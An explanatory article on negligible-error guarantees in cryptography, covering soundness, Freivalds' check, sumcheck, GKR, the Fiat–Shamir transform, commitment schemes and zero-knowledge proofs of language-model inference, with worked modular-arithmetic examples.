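# Negligible-error guarantees from cryptography in AI verification and watermark detection

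## What is a negligible error, and how does it sit between impossible and rare?

A negligible-error guarantee is a mathematical bound on how often a check can go wrong, so low that nobody expects ever to see a failure. Cryptographers have worked with such guarantees since the 1980s. In artificial intelligence, they appear mainly in proofs of inference and watermark detectors. A proof of inference is a cryptographic proof that a particular model, run on a particular input, gave a particular output. A customer who suspects a provider of secretly running a cheaper model could ask for one. For watermarking, a company can use a secret key to steer the random choices its language model makes while writing, and later use the same key to detect the text. The detector should almost never flag text unrelated to the key.

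Plenty of ordinary software also has a low error rate. A spam filter's rate comes from counting its mistakes on a sample of emails, whereas the error bound on a proof of inference comes from a theorem. The bound holds against people who are trying to make the check fail, but it often depends on the unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard.

### Soundness and completeness

In a check of this kind, a prover makes a claim and supplies evidence for it, and a verifier examines the evidence and accepts or rejects the claim. Completeness means that the verifier accepts true claims, and soundness means that it does not accept false ones. The soundness error is the largest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) defines this formally for interactive proofs, in which the prover and verifier exchange messages. The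 bound on the error must hold for every input and every strategy a cheating prover might use, and the probability is taken only over the verifier's own random choices.

The same terms apply to a watermark detector. The claim is that a text carries the watermark, and the random choice is the secret key, which the operator draws once. A complete detector recognises watermarked text, and a sound one does not flag any text unrelated to its key.

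The soundness error is the chance that the verifier accepts a claim given that the claim is false. The chance that an accepted claim is false is a different quantity, because it also depends on how often provers cheat.

Accepting a small chance of error can greatly reduce how much information two parties need to exchange. In Thaler's opening example, two people at opposite ends of a country each hold a file of n characters and want to know whether the files are identical. Any method that is always right requires them, in the worst case, to send as much information as the whole file contains. If they accept a chance of error below 1/n, one of them can send just two numbers, a random value and a short fingerprint computed from the file and that value. Interactive proofs also benefit from randomness. If the verifier used none, the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation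 beforehand, so the questions would serve no purpose.

Repeating a check reduces its soundness error. Textbook definitions often require only that this error be at most 1/3, a figure Thaler describes as mere convention. If the check always accepts true claims, the verifier can run it k times with fresh randomness and reject unless every run passes, which reduces the error to at most (1/3)^k. With 81 runs, the error is below 2^-128.

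### What makes an error negligible

Designers of cryptographic systems can adjust a security parameter, n, which might be the length of a key in bits. Increasing n means a little more work for honest users and should mean vastly more for attackers. An error is negligible if, as n grows, it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n, so that it is eventually smaller than 1/n^2, 1/n^10, and even 1/n^1000.

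The definition uses polynomials so that a rare event stays rare even when somebody repeats the experiment as often as is feasible. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, describes this goal as "a robust notion of rareness". Theorists usually treat a number of steps as feasible if some polynomial in n bounds it. Goldreich therefore requires that after any polynomial number of tries, the chance of even one success stays below 1% once n is large enough.

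The error 2^-n meets this condition and 1/n^10 does not, although for small n the second is the smaller number.

| n | 2^-n | 1/n^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2^-16 | 2^-40 |
| 64 | 2^-64 | 2^-60 |
| 128 | 2^-128 | 2^-70 |
| 256 | 2^-256 | 2^-80 |

An attacker who succeeds with probability 1/n^10 per try can make n^11 tries, which is still a polynomial number, and will almost certainly succeed. Raising n does not help, because the number of tries the attacker can make grows with it. If the error is 2^-n instead, the chance that any of the n^11 tries succeeds is at most n^11/2^n, which is 2^-51 at n = 128 and 2^-168 at n = 256. LibreTexts' *What Qualifies as Negligible Success Probability* gives the example of an attacker blindly guessing a secret key, whose chance of hitting the key with any polynomial number of guesses falls to zero as the key gets longer.

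When there are infinitely many possible attackers, each with its own success probability, the definition can be read in two ways. It could require only that each probability be negligible, or it could require a single negligible function that eventually bounds them all. Bellare (1997), in *A note on negligible functions*, proved that the two readings are equivalent. Roughly, this means a cryptographic scheme has a definite security level of its own, without a separate level for each attacker.

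Negligibility describes how an error shrinks as n grows, so it doesn't determine whether a specific error, such as 2^-60, is small enough for a given product. To judge that, engineers count bits of security. With b bits, an attack needs about 2^b steps, or succeeds with probability about 2^-b per try. How many bits are enough depends on how the attacker can make attempts. Thaler considers a 60-bit protocol in which each attempt requires a live exchange with the verifier. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that any of 2^30 attempts succeeds is at most 2^-30. Making that many attempts at one per second would take more than thirty years.

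An attacker who can test guesses privately on their own machine has a much better chance of succeeding. Thaler notes that nearly 2^64 evaluations of a common hash function cost about $45,000 on graphics processors in 2020, and by 2022 the world's bitcoin miners were computing 2^80 hashes every 18 hours. The usual recommendation for proofs open to private attack is therefore at least 100 or 128 bits.

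### Impossible, negligible and rare

Three claims about a check can sound alike and promise quite different things.

- An impossible error has probability zero.
- A negligible error can happen, but its probability stays under a negligible bound for every input a cheater may choose, and only the checker's own random choices enter into that probability.
- A rare error is one that has seldom turned up in some collection of cases. It is a frequency on a distribution, which testers can estimate only for the kinds of case they thought to collect.

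The Miller–Rabin test, a standard way for software to check whether a large number is prime, has errors of more than one of these kinds. It draws a random number, the base, and checks an arithmetic condition that every prime satisfies for every base, so rejecting a prime is impossible. A composite number, one with smaller factors, can satisfy the condition for at most about a quarter of bases. The probability that it passes t rounds with independent random bases is therefore at most (1/4)^t. After forty rounds this bound is 2^-80, even for composites that someone built specifically to pass.

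OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, also documented an error below 2^-80, but that figure held only for randomly generated numbers. Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018), in *Prime and Prejudice*, traced it to a table of round counts for such numbers. A typical random composite is much easier to detect than the worst one, especially when it is large, so the table prescribes fewer rounds for longer numbers. Albrecht and colleagues built 2048-bit composites that OpenSSL's default test declared prime with probability 1/16, which is the (1/4)^t bound for t = 2 rounds.

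The 2^-80 figure was correct, and because mathematicians had proved it, it was more certain than any measured frequency. But it applied only to numbers that nobody had picked on purpose, so the error counts as rare when facing a cheater, who can choose them.

The other condition, that the randomness belongs to the checker, matters just as much. The same study examined GNU GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, which started its random number generator from the same state every time. The bases therefore depended only on the number under test, so anyone could work them out beforehand. Albrecht and colleagues constructed a 1024-bit composite that passed all of the 15 rounds GMP recommended as a minimum. The test wrongly accepted this number every time, even though the theoretical error for 15 rounds was (1/4)^15, about one in a billion.

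Goldreich's general reason for insisting on worst cases is that the attacker acts after the designer has finished, and will push the system into whatever untypical state suits the attack. Any assumption about the attacker's strategy is therefore unsafe, and Goldreich regards only assumptions about the attacker's computing power as justifiable.

### Freivalds' check

A method for checking matrix multiplication, published by Rūsiņš Freivalds in 1977, is a simple but complete example of negligible error. It is also relevant to AI verification, because matrix multiplication is most of the work in running a language model.

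Someone gives a verifier three n-by-n matrices A, B and C and claims that AB = C. The entries come from a finite field F, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the integers modulo a prime p. The verifier picks a vector x whose n entries are independent random elements of F. It computes Bx, then A(Bx), then Cx, and accepts if A(Bx) = Cx. This takes about 3n^2 multiplications, while computing AB by the schoolbook method takes n^3. For n = 4096, that is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

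If AB = C, the two sides agree for every x, so rejecting a true claim is impossible. If the claim is false, D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d, say in row j and column k. The verifier accepts only if Dx = 0, so row j of D times x must be zero. With every entry of x except x_k fixed, this becomes an equation d·x_k = c, which has exactly one solution in a field because d is nonzero. The verifier draws x_k at random from |F| possibilities, so it hits that solution with probability 1/|F|. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/|F|.

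With a field of about 2^61 elements, such as the integers modulo the prime 2^61 − 1, one trial errs with probability at most about 2^-61. Two trials with independent vectors both err with probability at most about 2^-122. These bounds do not depend on n or on how many entries of C are wrong.

The error depends on how the verifier draws x. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) shows that when the entries are only 0 or 1, the error is 1/2 per round, so it takes 61 rounds to match a single trial over the large field. Thaler's version draws one random r and uses the powers 1, r, r^2 and so on as the entries. This needs fewer random numbers but raises the error to (n − 1)/|F|, about 2^-49 for n = 4096 and the same field.

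*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for checking language-model computations that a user has sent to an untrusted server. It considers saving computation by testing an output of length m with a vector that is zero in all but t positions. If the output is wrong in a single place, this check misses the error with probability at least 1 − t/m, which is about 99% for t = 40 and m = 4096, although it would catch nearly every accidental fault that scrambled the whole output. *Maverick* fixes this weakness with an error-correcting code, which spreads any single error over many positions before the verifier samples.

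C must also be fixed before the verifier draws x, as a small example modulo 7 shows. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The true product has rows (4, 6) and (3, 5). A cheater who learns that x will be (1, 2) can submit (5, 4) as the second row. This row gives 5·1 + 4·2 = 13, and the true row gives 3·1 + 5·2 = 13, so the false matrix passes with certainty. A cheater who sees x first can do this in a field of any size, as long as n is at least 2, by adding to a true row any nonzero row whose product with x is zero.

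*Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, states the error bound of Freivalds' check for a fixed incorrect matrix product over a field. Models normally compute with rounded decimals, for which even honest results may not match exactly, so Merbaum and colleagues first convert the numbers to integers and work in a 31-bit field. One trial of the check then errs with a probability of about 2^-31.

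### When the bound rests on a hard problem

Freivalds' check works even against a cheater with unlimited computing power, because that power doesn't help the cheater guess x. This is called statistical soundness, and it requires no hardness assumption. Computational soundness is weaker because it holds only against cheaters with feasible computing power. Thaler calls statistically sound protocols "proofs" and those that are only computationally sound "arguments".

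In an argument, convincing evidence for a false claim may well exist, and security depends on that evidence being hard to find. One example is a commitment, a short value that fixes hidden data so that its owner cannot later pass off different data as the original. A hash function can produce one by reducing a file of any length to 256 bits. There are far more files than 256-bit values, so many files must share the same commitment. The commitment is useful only because nobody knows how to find two files that share one. By relying on this difficulty, designers get properties that statistically sound proofs cannot offer, and in many protocols a single short message that anyone can check.

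The belief that nobody can find such a pair is a hardness assumption, an unproved statement that no feasible computation solves a given problem. Another well-known hardness assumption is that factoring is hard. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product seems infeasible, so multiplication is a candidate for what cryptographers call a one-way function. Goldreich explains that a proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P differs from NP, which is a famous open question in computer science. For now, these assumptions rest on the shared belief of many researchers.

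A reduction connects a scheme to its assumption by turning any attacker who beats the scheme's bound into a program that solves the hard problem. If no such program exists, no attacker can beat the bound. Goldreich notes that all conditional results in the field have this form.

One of Goldreich's examples concerns a generator whose output strings no feasible program can tell from truly random ones, except with a tiny advantage. (The advantage is the difference between how often the program answers "generated" on generated strings and how often it does so on random ones.) An attacker who sees m strings at once can have at most m times that advantage. Suppose its advantage is ε, and consider m + 1 sequences of m strings, where the first is all generated, the last is all random, and each differs from the one before by a single string. The rate at which the attacker answers "generated" changes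 by ε between the first sequence and the last, so it changes by ε/m in an average step. A program can then test one string of unknown origin by putting it in a random position, filling the places before it with random strings and the places after it with generated ones, and running the attacker on the result. This program has advantage ε/m on a single string. If the assumption caps that at 2^-128 and m is 2^20, then ε is at most 2^-108.

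The reduction doesn't depend on how the attacker works, so it covers methods of attack that nobody has thought of yet. It loses twenty bits of security here, which a careful designer subtracts before quoting a security level. It also doesn't make the underlying problem any harder. If someone finds a fast way to tell the generator's strings from random ones, the reduction is still a correct theorem, but it no longer supports the bound. Goldreich asks why one should bother with reductions instead of simply assuming that the new scheme is secure. One reason is that a new definition may be impossible to satisfy, and a construction from a simpler, widely believed assumption shows that it can be met.

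## How can a verifier catch a false claim about a computation without repeating it?

Freivalds' check handles one operation. To check a whole program, a verifier needs a method that covers any sequence of steps. Spot checks alone aren't enough, because recomputing a few random steps would almost certainly miss a single false step among a million.

MIT's lecture notes *GKR Protocol* (2026) describe a more systematic attempt. They treat the computation as a circuit, a layered network of gates that each combine two values from the layer before. If the final output is false, the prover must also lie about at least one of the two values that went into it, or the arithmetic will not match. The verifier asks for both values, picks one at random, asks what went into that one, and continues back to the input, which it knows. But at any layer it may pick a true value, and then it can miss the lie.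 With D layers, the chance of catching a cheating prover can be as low as 2^-D, about one in a million for twenty layers.

Both attempts fail because a false claim can depend on an error in a single place. Successful methods first use polynomials to spread that error over a huge number of places.

### Turning a computation into polynomials

A compiler first turns the program into an arithmetic circuit, in which every gate adds or multiplies two elements of a finite field F. Logical operations translate easily. With 1 for true and 0 for false, x AND y becomes xy, NOT x becomes 1 − x, and x OR y becomes x + y − xy. The formula (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ then becomes the polynomial

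g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃.

On zeros and ones, g gives the same answers as the formula. It also has values at points such as (10, 7, 2), which have no logical meaning but are very useful to a verifier.

A list of data can also be encoded as a polynomial. For any list of 2^v field elements, exactly one polynomial in v variables reproduces the list on inputs of zeros and ones without raising any variable above the first power. This polynomial is called the list's multilinear extension. Thaler gives the example of the list 1, 2, 1, 4, whose extension simplifies to 1 + x₂ + 2x₁x₂. If someone changes the final 4 to a 5, the extension becomes 1 + x₂ + 3x₁x₂. Although the lists still agree in three of four places, the polynomials differ by x₁x₂, so they agree only where x₁ or x₂ is zero. In the field of integers modulo 101, that is 201 of the 10,201 points, or about 2%.

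More generally, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree at most d agree on at most a fraction d/|F| of all points. The total degree of a polynomial is the largest sum of exponents in any of its terms, so x₁x₂ has total degree 2. With one variable, the lemma holds because the difference of the two polynomials is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, which has at most d roots. The short fingerprint for comparing two distant files relies on this one-variable case.

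A verifier can therefore test whether two polynomials are equal by comparing them at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree 20 over a field of 2^61 elements pass this test with probability below 2^-56. However, the verifier often lacks the computing power to evaluate one of the polynomials at even one point.

### The sumcheck protocol

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised the sumcheck protocol to avoid this difficulty. In the protocol, a prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs made of zeros and ones. A polynomial with v variables has 2^v such inputs, too many for the verifier to try. Many useful claims take this form. For the polynomial g above, the sum is the number of inputs that make the formula true, which is 5.

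The protocol has one round per variable. Here is an honest run modulo 101.

1. The prover leaves x₁ free, adds up g over the four settings of the other two variables, and sends the result, 2 + X. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total: 2 + 3 = 5. It then draws a random value, say 10, and sends it. At 10 the polynomial equals 12, so the prover must now justify the claim that g(10, x₂, x₃) sums to 12.
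2. The prover leaves x₂ free and sends 1 + 10X. The verifier checks that 1 + 11 = 12 and draws another random value, 7. The new claim is that g(10, 7, x₃) sums to 71.
3. The prover sends 70 + 32X. The values at 0 and 1 are 70 and 102, which add up to 71 modulo 101. The verifier draws 2, where this polynomial equals 33.
4. The verifier computes g(10, 7, 2) itself, gets 33, and accepts.

Suppose instead that the prover claims a total of 6. The honest first polynomial would fail the verifier's check, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 2 + 2X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6. This polynomial passes the check, but at the random point 10 it equals 22, while the true sum there is 12. The prover now has to defend the false claim that the sum is 22, and the same thing happens in every round.

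| Round | True polynomial | Cheater's polynomial | Random value | True result | Cheater's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + X | 2 + 2X | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 2 | 1 + 10X | 1 + 20X | 7 | 71 | 40 |
| 3 | 70 + 32X | 70 + X | 2 | 33 | 72 |

The cheater's messages pass all three round checks. The verifier catches the false claim only in the last step, when it computes g(10, 7, 2) and gets 33 instead of 72. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) works through a similar case modulo 7 to show why the verifier can't skip this final evaluation.

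The cheater escapes only if the false and true polynomials agree at one of the random values. The claim carried into the next round is then true, and the cheater can behave honestly from then on. In the table, each pair agrees only at X = 0. In general, if no variable is raised to a power above d, the two polynomials agree at no more than d points, so the chance of escape is at most d/|F| per round. By the union bound, the soundness error over v rounds is at most vd/|F|, which is 3/101 here.

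In a more realistic case, v = 24, d = 3 and the field has about 2^61 elements. The error is then at most 72/2^61, or about 2^-55. Adding up the polynomial directly would take nearly 17 million evaluations. The verifier evaluates it only once and reads 24 polynomials with four coefficients each, which fit in less than 800 bytes. The prover still does work proportional to the size of the full sum. The bound doesn't depend on any hardness assumption, so sumcheck is statistically sound.

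### Chaining sumchecks through a circuit

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published a protocol in 2008, now known as GKR, that applies sumcheck to any layered arithmetic circuit. Like the failed method of tracing a false claim from gate to gate, GKR works backwards from the output to the input. But each claim in GKR concerns a random combination of all the values in a layer, so the verifier never has to guess which gate the prover lied about.

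The values of the gates in layer i form a list. Let W_i be its multilinear extension, with layer 0 as the output. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from layer i + 1, which gives the equation

W_i(z) = Σ [ add_i(z, b, c) · (W_{i+1}(b) + W_{i+1}(c)) + mult_i(z, b, c) · W_{i+1}(b) · W_{i+1}(c) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of gate labels b and c in layer i + 1, written in zeros and ones. The polynomial add_i describes the wiring. For gate labels, it is 1 if gate z adds the values of gates b and c, and 0 otherwise. The polynomial mult_i does the same for multiplication.

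Since the right-hand side is a sum over zeros and ones, the prover and verifier can run sumcheck on it. The verifier doesn't know W_{i+1}, but it only has to evaluate the polynomial being summed at the end, at a single random point (b*, c*). For that it needs the values of W_{i+1} at b* and c*, which it asks the prover for. These values are two new claims about the next layer. To keep the number of claims from doubling at every layer, the prover also sends a one-variable polynomial that describes W_{i+1} along the line through b* and c*. The verifier checks that this polynomial matches the two values, picks a random point on the line, and carries only the claim at that point into the next layer. The claim left at the bottom layer is about the input, and the verifier checks it without the prover's help.

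The total error is at most the sum of the errors from each step, by the union bound. For example, a circuit with twenty layers of 2^20 gates each has about 21 million gates. Each sumcheck has 40 variables of degree at most 2, so it adds at most 80/|F| to the error, and each line test adds at most 20/|F|. Over twenty layers the total is at most 2000/|F|, or about 2^-50 for a field of 2^61 elements. The prover sends about 2,800 field elements, or roughly 23 kilobytes.

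The verifier must also evaluate the wiring polynomials at random points. This is fast when the wiring follows a regular pattern, but for an arbitrary circuit the verifier may have to go through every gate once. Thaler also warns that a general protocol is seldom the most efficient choice for a particular job. For matrix multiplication, a specialized sumcheck is far more efficient than GKR on a multiplication circuit.

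### Where cryptography comes in

At the end of GKR, the verifier has to evaluate a polynomial built from the whole input, which for a model includes the weights. A customer checking a provider's model can't do this if the provider keeps the weights secret, and wouldn't want to if they take up hundreds of gigabytes.

The prover can commit to the hidden data instead. With a polynomial commitment, the prover fixes a polynomial and later reveals its value at any point the verifier names, along with a short proof that the value is correct. The prover can also commit to every intermediate value in the computation at the outset, so the verifier doesn't have to work through the layers one at a time. In *Sum-check Is All You Need*, Thaler (2025) divides most of the prover's work in modern short proofs into two tasks, committing to data and proving that the committed data is well formed. Thaler argues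 that the fastest systems use sumcheck to reduce the work in both.

Joe Kilian showed in 1992 how a commitment can make a proof short. He started with a probabilistically checkable proof, a long proof with enough redundancy that someone who reads a few random places will probably notice any error. Instead of sending it all, the prover commits to it with a Merkle tree, hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one 32-byte value, the root, remains. The prover sends the root, and the verifier then names some random places. To reveal one entry out of 2^30, the prover sends the entry and 30 neighbouring hashes, about a kilobyte, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root.

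Like any hash commitment, a Merkle tree is only computationally binding, meaning that its owner cannot open it in two different ways as long as nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. If the long proof is fixed before the verifier picks its questions, it is sound against any prover, however much computing power the prover has. In Kilian's protocol, only the difficulty of finding hash collisions keeps the proof fixed, so the protocol as a whole is only computationally sound. Its error is at most the error of the random checks plus the probability that a cheating prover breaks the commitment. Asking more questions or using a larger field can reduce the first part but not the second.

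A University of Tartu lecture states the trade-off as "proofs cannot be succinct, but arguments can". This applies to claims about hidden data in general. GKR proofs are short and statistically sound, but their verifier has the entire input.

### Knowledge soundness

A claim about a commitment can also be true but useless. Suppose a provider publishes a 32-byte hash of a model's weights and claims that some weights with this hash produce a certain output. Many possible files share each hash, so for almost any output, some file with the right hash would produce it, even though nobody could ever find that file. The truth of the claim therefore doesn't show that the provider has such weights, which is what the customer wants to know.

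Attema, Fehr and colleagues (2026) give the standard definition of this stronger property, knowledge soundness, in *The Fiat–Shamir Transformation of (Γ1, . . . , Γμ)-Special-Sound Interactive Proofs*. It requires an efficient algorithm, called an extractor, that can run the prover, rewind it to an earlier moment, and ask it different questions. From the answers, the extractor must recover the hidden data with a probability closely related to the prover's chance of convincing the verifier. Nobody runs the extractor in practice, but its existence shows that anyone who can pass the check could also compute the data. If the commitment is binding, that data must be what the prover committed to.

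The knowledge error is roughly the chance that a prover passes without having the data. Attema and colleagues calculate it for a verifier who opens ℓ random entries out of n in a Merkle tree. A prover missing one entry passes with probability 1 − ℓ/n, which is close to 1 when ℓ is much smaller than n. Merbaum and colleagues' sparse test of a model's output had the same weakness, and an error-correcting code is again the remedy.

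### The Fiat–Shamir transform

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who takes part, according to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture. An outsider who reads the transcript can't tell whether the verifier chose the questions at random or agreed on them with the prover beforehand. A provider would also have to run the proof separately with each customer.

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing the verifier's random questions with the outputs of a hash function. For sumcheck, the prover hashes the claim together with the first polynomial to get the first random value, then hashes the claim with the first two polynomials to get the second, and so on. It publishes all its polynomials in a single message, and anyone can recompute the hashes and make the usual checks. This works for public-coin protocols, in which the verifier sends only random values and keeps no secrets. Sumcheck,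 GKR and Kilian's protocol are public-coin. In 1994, Silvio Micali used Kilian's approach to obtain short non-interactive proofs.

The hash must include the prover's message. Thaler considers a faulty version that hashes only the round number, which would let the prover compute every random value in advance. In the example modulo 101, a cheater who claims a total of 6 and knows that the first random value will be 10 can send the polynomial 61 + 86X. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, as the false claim requires, and at 10 it equals 12, the true value. Every later check then passes. Hashing the polynomial prevents this, because any change to the polynomial also changes the random value. The hash must also include the claim, and some implementations that left it out were open to attack.

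Security proofs for the transform usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, a function whose outputs are independent random values. Real hash functions are not random oracles, and an attack published in 2025 exploited the difference.

### Retrying in private

Even with a perfect random oracle, the transform changes what the soundness error means, because a cheater can now test false proofs without the verifier seeing the failed attempts and publish only one that works.

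The earlier sumcheck, with 24 variables, degree 3 and a field of about 2^61 elements, has an error of about 2^-55 in a live conversation. Offline, the cheater can pick a false first polynomial that agrees with the true one at three points, hash it to get the random value, and check whether that value is one of the three. If not, the cheater tries another polynomial. Each hash succeeds with probability 3/2^61, so a success takes about 2^59.4 hashes on average. Computing 2^64 hashes cost about $45,000 in 2020. The cheater needs about a twenty-fourth as many, so the hashing for one false proof would cost less than $2,000.

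As a rule of thumb, Q hash evaluations multiply the error by about Q. For a broad class of interactive protocols with knowledge error κ, Attema and colleagues prove that the transformed protocol has knowledge error at most (Q + 1)κ, for any number of rounds. They also show that a cheater can nearly reach this bound for one simple protocol in the class.

Outside this class the loss can be as large as Q^μ, where μ is the number of rounds in which the verifier asks a question. In an exercise from Thaler, a verifier runs a one-question check 81 times in sequence, and a cheater passes each run with probability 1/3. In a live conversation, the cheater passes all 81 runs with probability below 2^-128. After the transform, the cheater can retry the first run, changing some irrelevant detail of the message each time, until it passes, then keep that run and do the same for the next. Each run takes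 three tries on average, so the whole forgery takes about 243. If the prover must instead send the opening messages of all 81 runs together, and one hash determines all 81 questions, the cheater must pass every run at once, and each try again succeeds with probability below 2^-128.

Sumcheck and GKR avoid this larger loss. Canetti and colleagues proved in 2019 that both have round-by-round soundness, meaning that once a prover is defending a false claim, each later round has only a negligible chance of leaving it with a true one. Drawing the random values from a larger field fixes the weak 61-bit example. With 2^128 elements, the chance that any of 2^80 hashes succeeds is about 2^-46. Soundness is still only computational, since a cheater with unlimited time could retry until an attempt succeeded.

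### Three families of commitment

The commitment scheme largely determines how long a proof is, which hardness assumptions it needs, and whether anyone has to be trusted to set it up. Most systems use one of three families of commitment schemes.

Pairing-based schemes give the shortest proofs. They use elliptic curves, on which computing the multiple aG of a point G is easy but recovering a from G and aG seems infeasible. In the KZG scheme, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, somebody picks a secret number s, publishes the points G, sG, s²G and so on, and destroys s. Anyone can then commit to a polynomial p by computing p(s)G from these points, without knowing s. To show that p(z) = y, the prover commits to the quotient (p(X) − y)/(X − z), which is a polynomial only if the claim is true. A pairing, an operation on certain curves, lets the verifier check the division at s. This is a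 Schwartz–Zippel test that uses the same hidden random point for everyone. Anyone who kept a copy of s could open commitments to false values, so large projects have many participants generate s jointly, which is secure as long as at least one of them deletes their share.

Groth16, a complete proof system built on pairings, also hides the verifier's questions in its setup, so it doesn't need the Fiat–Shamir transform, but it needs a new setup for each circuit. According to lecture notes from Stanford, the smallest pairing-based proofs consist of three group elements, about 128 bytes, whatever the size of the computation.

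Schemes based only on discrete logarithms, the problem of recovering a from aG, need no secret setup. A Pedersen commitment to the numbers a₁, …, aₙ is the point a₁G₁ + … + aₙGₙ, where the Gs are public random points. Opening it to two different lists of numbers would reveal a relation among these points, and finding one is as hard as computing discrete logarithms. An inner-product argument then proves a statement about the committed numbers by repeatedly folding the list in half, and the prover sends two points per fold. For 2^20 numbers this takes 40 points, or about 1.3 kilobytes, but the verifier's work still grows in proportion to the length of the list. Hyrax, another scheme in this family, reduces that work but has longer proofs. a16z crypto's *FAQ on Jolt's initial implementation* lists Hyrax's transparency, meaning its lack of a secret setup, among the reasons for choosing it for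 the proof system Jolt.

Hash-based schemes don't use elliptic curves. In FRI, the best-known method, the prover evaluates the polynomial at several times more points than are needed to determine it, and commits to the results with a Merkle tree. These extra evaluations form an error-correcting code. The prover then uses random values from the verifier to fold the polynomial repeatedly, halving its degree each time, and the verifier checks the folds by opening the commitments at random positions. The notes *Zero Knowledge Proof* give the proof length as about (λ/log(1/ρ)) · log²(k) hash values for λ bits of security, where k is the degree and 1/ρ is the factor by which the prover extends the data. With λ = 100, k = 2^20 and a factor of 4, this comes to 20,000 hashes, or 640 kilobytes, though practical systems shorten the proof considerably by sharing hashes between openings. A larger factor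 also shortens the proof but slows the prover. The number of openings needed for a given error depends partly on what mathematicians can prove about the code.

| Family | Hardness assumption | Setup | Size for about 2^20 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing-based (KZG, Groth16) | Several problems on curves with pairings, at least one stronger than discrete logarithms being hard | A secret that someone must destroy | 32–48 bytes for a KZG opening, 128 bytes for a Groth16 proof |
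| Discrete-logarithm (Pedersen, inner-product arguments) | Discrete logarithms are hard | Public random points | About 1.3 kilobytes |
| Hash-based (FRI) | Hash collisions are hard to find | A choice of hash function | Up to about 640 kilobytes |

The longer, hash-based proofs are better protected against quantum computers. A large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to find discrete logarithms, which would break both elliptic-curve families. *Frontiers and Open Problems*, a textbook chapter, notes that hash functions lack the periodic structure this algorithm exploits. The best known quantum attack on them only speeds up brute-force search, and longer hashes make up for that. Sumcheck-based provers can also use hash-based commitments through WHIR, a 2025 scheme designed for polynomials in many variables.

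## How is a language model's inference proved, and how small is the error?

Suppose a customer sends a prompt of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a provider that claims to run GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers often test proof systems on GPT-2 and treat its weights as secret, although anyone can download them. The provider returns an answer with a proof of inference. The proof should be zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals. Cryptographers call a short, non-interactive argument of knowledge with this property a zkSNARK.

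*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves a language model's inference with sumcheck, GKR and a polynomial commitment, and several later systems use a similar approach.

### From prompt to proof

Before any query arrives, the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. The model's architecture is public, so the provider and the verifier can build the same arithmetic circuit. Every later proof refers to the commitment, which stops the provider from secretly using a smaller model for some customers.

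Language models compute with real numbers, but the proof has to use elements of a finite field. Qu and colleagues write each real number x as S(q − z), where q is an integer, z is an offset, and S is a scale that the numbers in a layer typically share. With S = 0.01 and z = 0, the number 0.25 becomes 25 and 0.37 becomes 37. Negative integers wrap around, so −10 becomes 91 modulo 101. Real systems use much larger fields, so the model's sums never wrap around by accident. For example, a sum of 3,072 products of signed 16-bit integers stays below 2^42, while elliptic-curve systems typically use fields of about 2^255 elements.

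Multiplying two numbers changes the scale. The product 25 × 37 = 925 stands for 0.0925, so the model has to divide by 100 and round to return to the original scale, which gives 9. Rounding is not a field operation, and imitating it with additions and multiplications would be slow. Instead, the prover supplies the rounded result as advice, an extra value that the circuit checks rather than computes. The circuit checks that 925 = 100·9 + 25 and that the remainder, 25, lies between −50 and 49. Without the range check, the prover could claim any result, such as 3 with a remainder of 625.

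In each of its twelve blocks, GPT-2 multiplies, among other things, a 64 × 768 matrix A of activations by a 768 × 3072 matrix B of weights. (Activations are the intermediate values that the model computes for each token.) This one product takes about 151 million multiplications. The multilinear extensions of A, B and the product C satisfy

C̃(u, w) = Σ Ã(u, b) · B̃(b, w),

where the sum runs over the labels b of A's columns, written in zeros and ones. The verifier picks u and w at random, and the prover uses sumcheck to justify the value of the sum.

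After padding with zeros to powers of two, C has 64 × 4096 entries, so u and w have 18 coordinates in total, and b has ten. A wrong C agrees with the true one at a random point with probability at most 18/|F|, and the sumcheck adds at most 20/|F| to the error probability. In a live exchange using a field of 2^255 elements, the total error probability is below 2^-249. The prover sends 30 field elements for this step, less than a kilobyte. At the end, the verifier needs one value of B̃, which is a claim about the weights, and one value of Ã, which is a claim about the output of an earlier layer. The protocol then moves back to that layer.

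Between matrix products, the model applies functions that additions and multiplications can't express efficiently. One of these is softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by replacing each score x with e^x and dividing by the total. Qu and colleagues prepare a public table that lists the exponential for every allowed input. The prover then gives a lookup argument, a proof that every input–output pair it used appears in the table.

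One common type of lookup argument compares sums of fractions. Suppose the table holds the numbers 1 to 5 and the prover looked up 3, 3 and 5. It declares that it used 3 twice and 5 once, and the verifier checks at a random point t that

1/(t − 3) + 1/(t − 3) + 1/(t − 5) = 2/(t − 3) + 1/(t − 5).

If the prover had used 7, the left side would contain 1/(t − 7), and no combination of the table's fractions could match it at more than a few points. With m lookups in a table of n entries, the chance of a false match is at most about (m + n)/|F|. For 262,144 lookups and 2^16 entries, this bound is about 2^-43 in a field of 2^61 elements and 2^-237 in a field of 2^255.

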